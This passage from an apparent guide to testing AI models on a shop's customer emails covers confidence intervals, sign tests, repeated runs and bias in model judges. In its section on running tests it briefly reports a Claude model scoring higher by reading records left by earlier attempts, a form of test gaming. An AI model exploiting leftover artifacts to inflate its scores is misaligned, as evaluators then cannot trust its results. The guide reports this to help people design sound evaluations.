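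hamel.dev warns against writing detailed criteria too early, because people change their minds about what a good answer is as they read more of them. That seems to conflict with fixing the rule before the test, but the team can do its learning on old replies. If scoring still reveals a problem that nobody foresaw, the team should change the rule and rescore every reply from every model.

### Running the test

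Files left over from earlier attempts can give a model an unfair advantage. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude did better by reading the record of changes those attempts made. A fault in the test setup, such as too little memory, can also make many tasks fail at once for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

Someone should read a sample of the full records of the model's attempts, including the successful ones. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the official solution. If a capable model fails a task every time, the task itself may be faulty.

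Keeping the tasks private means keeping them off public websites and checking whether the model's provider may train on what the team sends. A team with good tasks but little capacity to run them may be able to have NIST run them instead. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that accepts tasks from outside experts. NIST withholds these tasks from developers, tests leading models on them and gives the contributors the results.

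### How much one score can show

If the model gets 24 of 30 random emails right, its score is 80%, but its success rate on similar emails could be quite different. The usual textbook interval for that rate relies on an approximation that works poorly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, the textbook's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

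(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share of tasks the model got right, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 66% to 94% | 63% to 90% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |

The textbook method does worst in the second row, because 30 correct replies can't prove that a model never fails. The choice of method matters less in larger tests. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 300 texts, where the two intervals differ by only half a percentage point at each end.

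A score of 24 out of 30 is enough for the shop to decide. The interval lies between 60% and 95%, so the model should write drafts and a person should check them. If the shop had set a single standard of 75%, even 80 out of 100 would not show whether the model met it. Even a perfect score on 30 tasks would not have justified sending replies unchecked, because the model would need 73 correct replies in a row to raise the lower end of the interval to 95%.

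A small test gives little information about particular kinds of task. If the model gets two of five emails about damaged goods right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such emails runs from 12% to 77%. Methods such as EvalTree or demand scales are better suited to tests with hundreds of tasks. With 30 tasks, an apparent weak spot is mainly a reason to collect more tasks of that kind.

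### Comparing two models

Two models should do the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set. Suppose the results on 100 emails are:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 68 | 12 |
| A fails | 5 | 15 |

Model A scores 80% and model B 73%. The 83 emails on which both succeeded or both failed don't help to decide which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 17 would be like a coin toss. The exact sign test asks how often 17 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5, in either direction:

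*p* = 2 × (1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380 + 6,188) / 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.14

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting zero to five heads. Equally good models would produce a split this uneven about one time in seven, so the test hasn't established that A is better. If one of B's five wins had gone to A, *p* would have been 0.049, just below the usual limit of 0.05, which is a good reason not to treat the limit as a sharp line. With 200 emails and the same proportions, *p* would be about 0.02.

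The shop may still have to choose now. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian comparisons partly because these give the probability that one model is better. A simple version assumes beforehand that A's true share of such wins is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and it gives A about a 95% chance of being better. Someone who expects the models to be similar might start as if the two had already split 20 such emails evenly, which lowers the chance to about 88%. Choosing A is sensible under either assumption if the models cost the same, but if A costs three times as much, the shop should probably run more tasks first.

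If the team tests many models, luck will probably inflate the best score, as it can in Chatbot Arena. The team should therefore test the top-scoring model again on new emails.

### Repeated runs

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so a reported improvement of two or three points could be noise.

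Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Someone choosing a model for this job from a single run would have picked Qwen after seeing the first but Gemini after seeing the third.

A model's overall score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) tested the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times, and its overall score out of 100 had a standard deviation of 0.94. But of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and was inconsistent on the other 16.

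Inconsistency does little harm to a programmer who can recognise a working solution and try again, but it matters to an office that needs the same report done correctly every week. An average score doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model with a 75% chance of success on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on three-quarters of its tasks and always fails on the rest, but retrying helps only with the first model.

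Running the same tasks more times doesn't substitute for testing more tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the tasks in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar tasks. Suppose a model always succeeds on 60% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, for an average of 80%. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

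| Test | Total runs | For these tasks | For similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, once each | 30 | ±11 | ±14 |
| 30 tasks, five times each | 150 | ±5 | ±10 |
| 150 tasks, once each | 150 | ±5 | ±6 |

If the shop wants to know how the model will handle future emails and has plenty of old ones, it should use its budget to test more of them rather than rerun the same ones. Repeated runs are the right test for an office that has only 30 recurring reports. Entering 120 successes from 150 runs of 30 tasks into the Wilson formula as if they came from 150 tasks gives an interval of 73% to 86%, which is too narrow for estimating the success rate on other, similar tasks.

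Repeats also guard against a fault that affects a whole run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a small *p*-value from one run of each system doesn't show that one is better. This matters most when a fault such as a slow server can spoil many tasks at once, because the sign test assumes that tasks fail independently. Running the models alternately, on two or three different days, reduces the risk.

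### Using a model as the judge

Code should do the scoring where it can, for example by checking that a refund is in the database. Free text needs a person or another model to judge it, and models tend to score their own output higher.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. To allow for a model's own answer being the best, they compared the rank it gave that answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

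GPT-5.6 Sol was the most biased toward its own answers, at 2.94 places. Its reported results imply that it ranked them just above second place on average, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 places was close to the largest possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second.

Removing the scoring criteria didn't fix the bias, which still averaged 1.26 places. Hiding the names didn't help either, since the judges were slightly less biased when they could see them. Ansari and colleagues suspect that judges respond to a familiar style or kind of reasoning. Doubling an answer's length was also associated with a gain of 1.31 places, though some longer answers may have been more complete.

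The study doesn't include a finished comparison with doctors' rankings, so it can't show which judge was most accurate. It does show that a model shouldn't be the only judge when its own answers are being compared. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families and reporting each judge's results separately. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that judges can also change their choice when the answers appear in a different order. The team should therefore show each pair in both orders.

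hamel.dev is more relaxed and considers it usually fine to use the same model for the work and the judging, provided its verdicts match a person's. This advice is for judges that look for one specific fault and answer pass or fail, which leaves less room for taste than ranking whole answers. It comes from experience rather than a controlled study, but the team can check it by comparing the judge with a person separately for each model's replies. A judge that is stricter with one model can reverse the result, even if its overall agreement with people is high.

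A judge that treats all models alike can still distort the scores. Suppose it passes 95% of good replies and catches 80% of bad ones. A model that is right 80% of the time still scores 80%, because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. A model that is right 50% of the time scores 57.5%, so a 30-point gap shrinks to 22.5. The team can correct for this with

true rate = (judge's pass rate − 0.20) / 0.75

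where 0.20 is the share of bad replies that the judge passes, and 0.75 is 0.95 minus 0.20. The corrected rate is only as accurate as the team's estimates of the judge's errors.

hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 human-scored examples for each kind of fault, with some held back for a final check. For a test of 30 emails, that is several times as much work as scoring the replies by hand. A model judge makes sense only for a team that will score hundreds of replies or repeat the test often.

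### Repeating the test

When a new version arrives, the team can run both versions on the same tasks and use the sign test again. If the old version passes nearly every task, the comparison can still reveal new faults, but it can't show much improvement. According to Anthropic, the software company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used short coding tasks and missed the model's progress on longer ones. If the team adds tasks, the new totals won't be comparable with the old ones, so it should keep a fixed core of tasks and report results on the additions separately.

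### Combining the evidence

Published scores are most useful before the shop runs its own test. They can help it choose two or three models to try, and other models' results show which kinds of task are likely to be hard. They can also give a starting guess for the success rate. If an older model got 60% of the shop's emails right and the new one scores about ten points higher on published tests of similar work, 70% is a reasonable guess.

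The team can combine this guess with its own results by treating the guess as a small number of imaginary tasks. If the guess counts as ten tasks, 70% means seven successes and three failures. Adding the team's 24 successes on 30 real tasks gives 31 out of 40, or 77.5%.

| Starting guess, worth ten tasks | After 24 of 30 | After 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 77.3% |
| 70% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
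| 90% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

Giving the guess the weight of ten tasks is a judgment. The weight is low because published scores come from other tasks, usually in another harness, and a team whose guesses have proved accurate could raise it. Bowyer and colleagues are wary of using such guesses at all, because the information behind them is often unreliable. A good safeguard is to try several guesses and see whether the decision changes. Here every combination leads to the same decision, to use the model for drafts. If the decision did depend on the guess, the team would need more tasks.

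The team should give a model's self-report no weight at first. If the self-report lists calculating partial refunds as a weakness, the team can add some partial refunds to the test, but should wait for the results before lowering its estimate of the success rate.

The team can give some weight to the estimates recorded before each task if they predict those results. If their AUROC is 0.70 on 24 successes and six failures, the 95% interval is roughly 0.48 to 0.92, so the estimates may be no better than chance. With the same AUROC on 80 successes and 20 failures, the interval is roughly 0.58 to 0.82, and the team can start using the estimates, after recalibration, to decide which replies to check first. The team may need more tasks if the estimates are less informative, as they were in the study by Kaddour and colleagues.

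The model's estimates should also be more accurate than an employee's guesses about which emails the model will get wrong. If an employee who reads the same emails can guess just as well, asking the model saves some time but adds no information.
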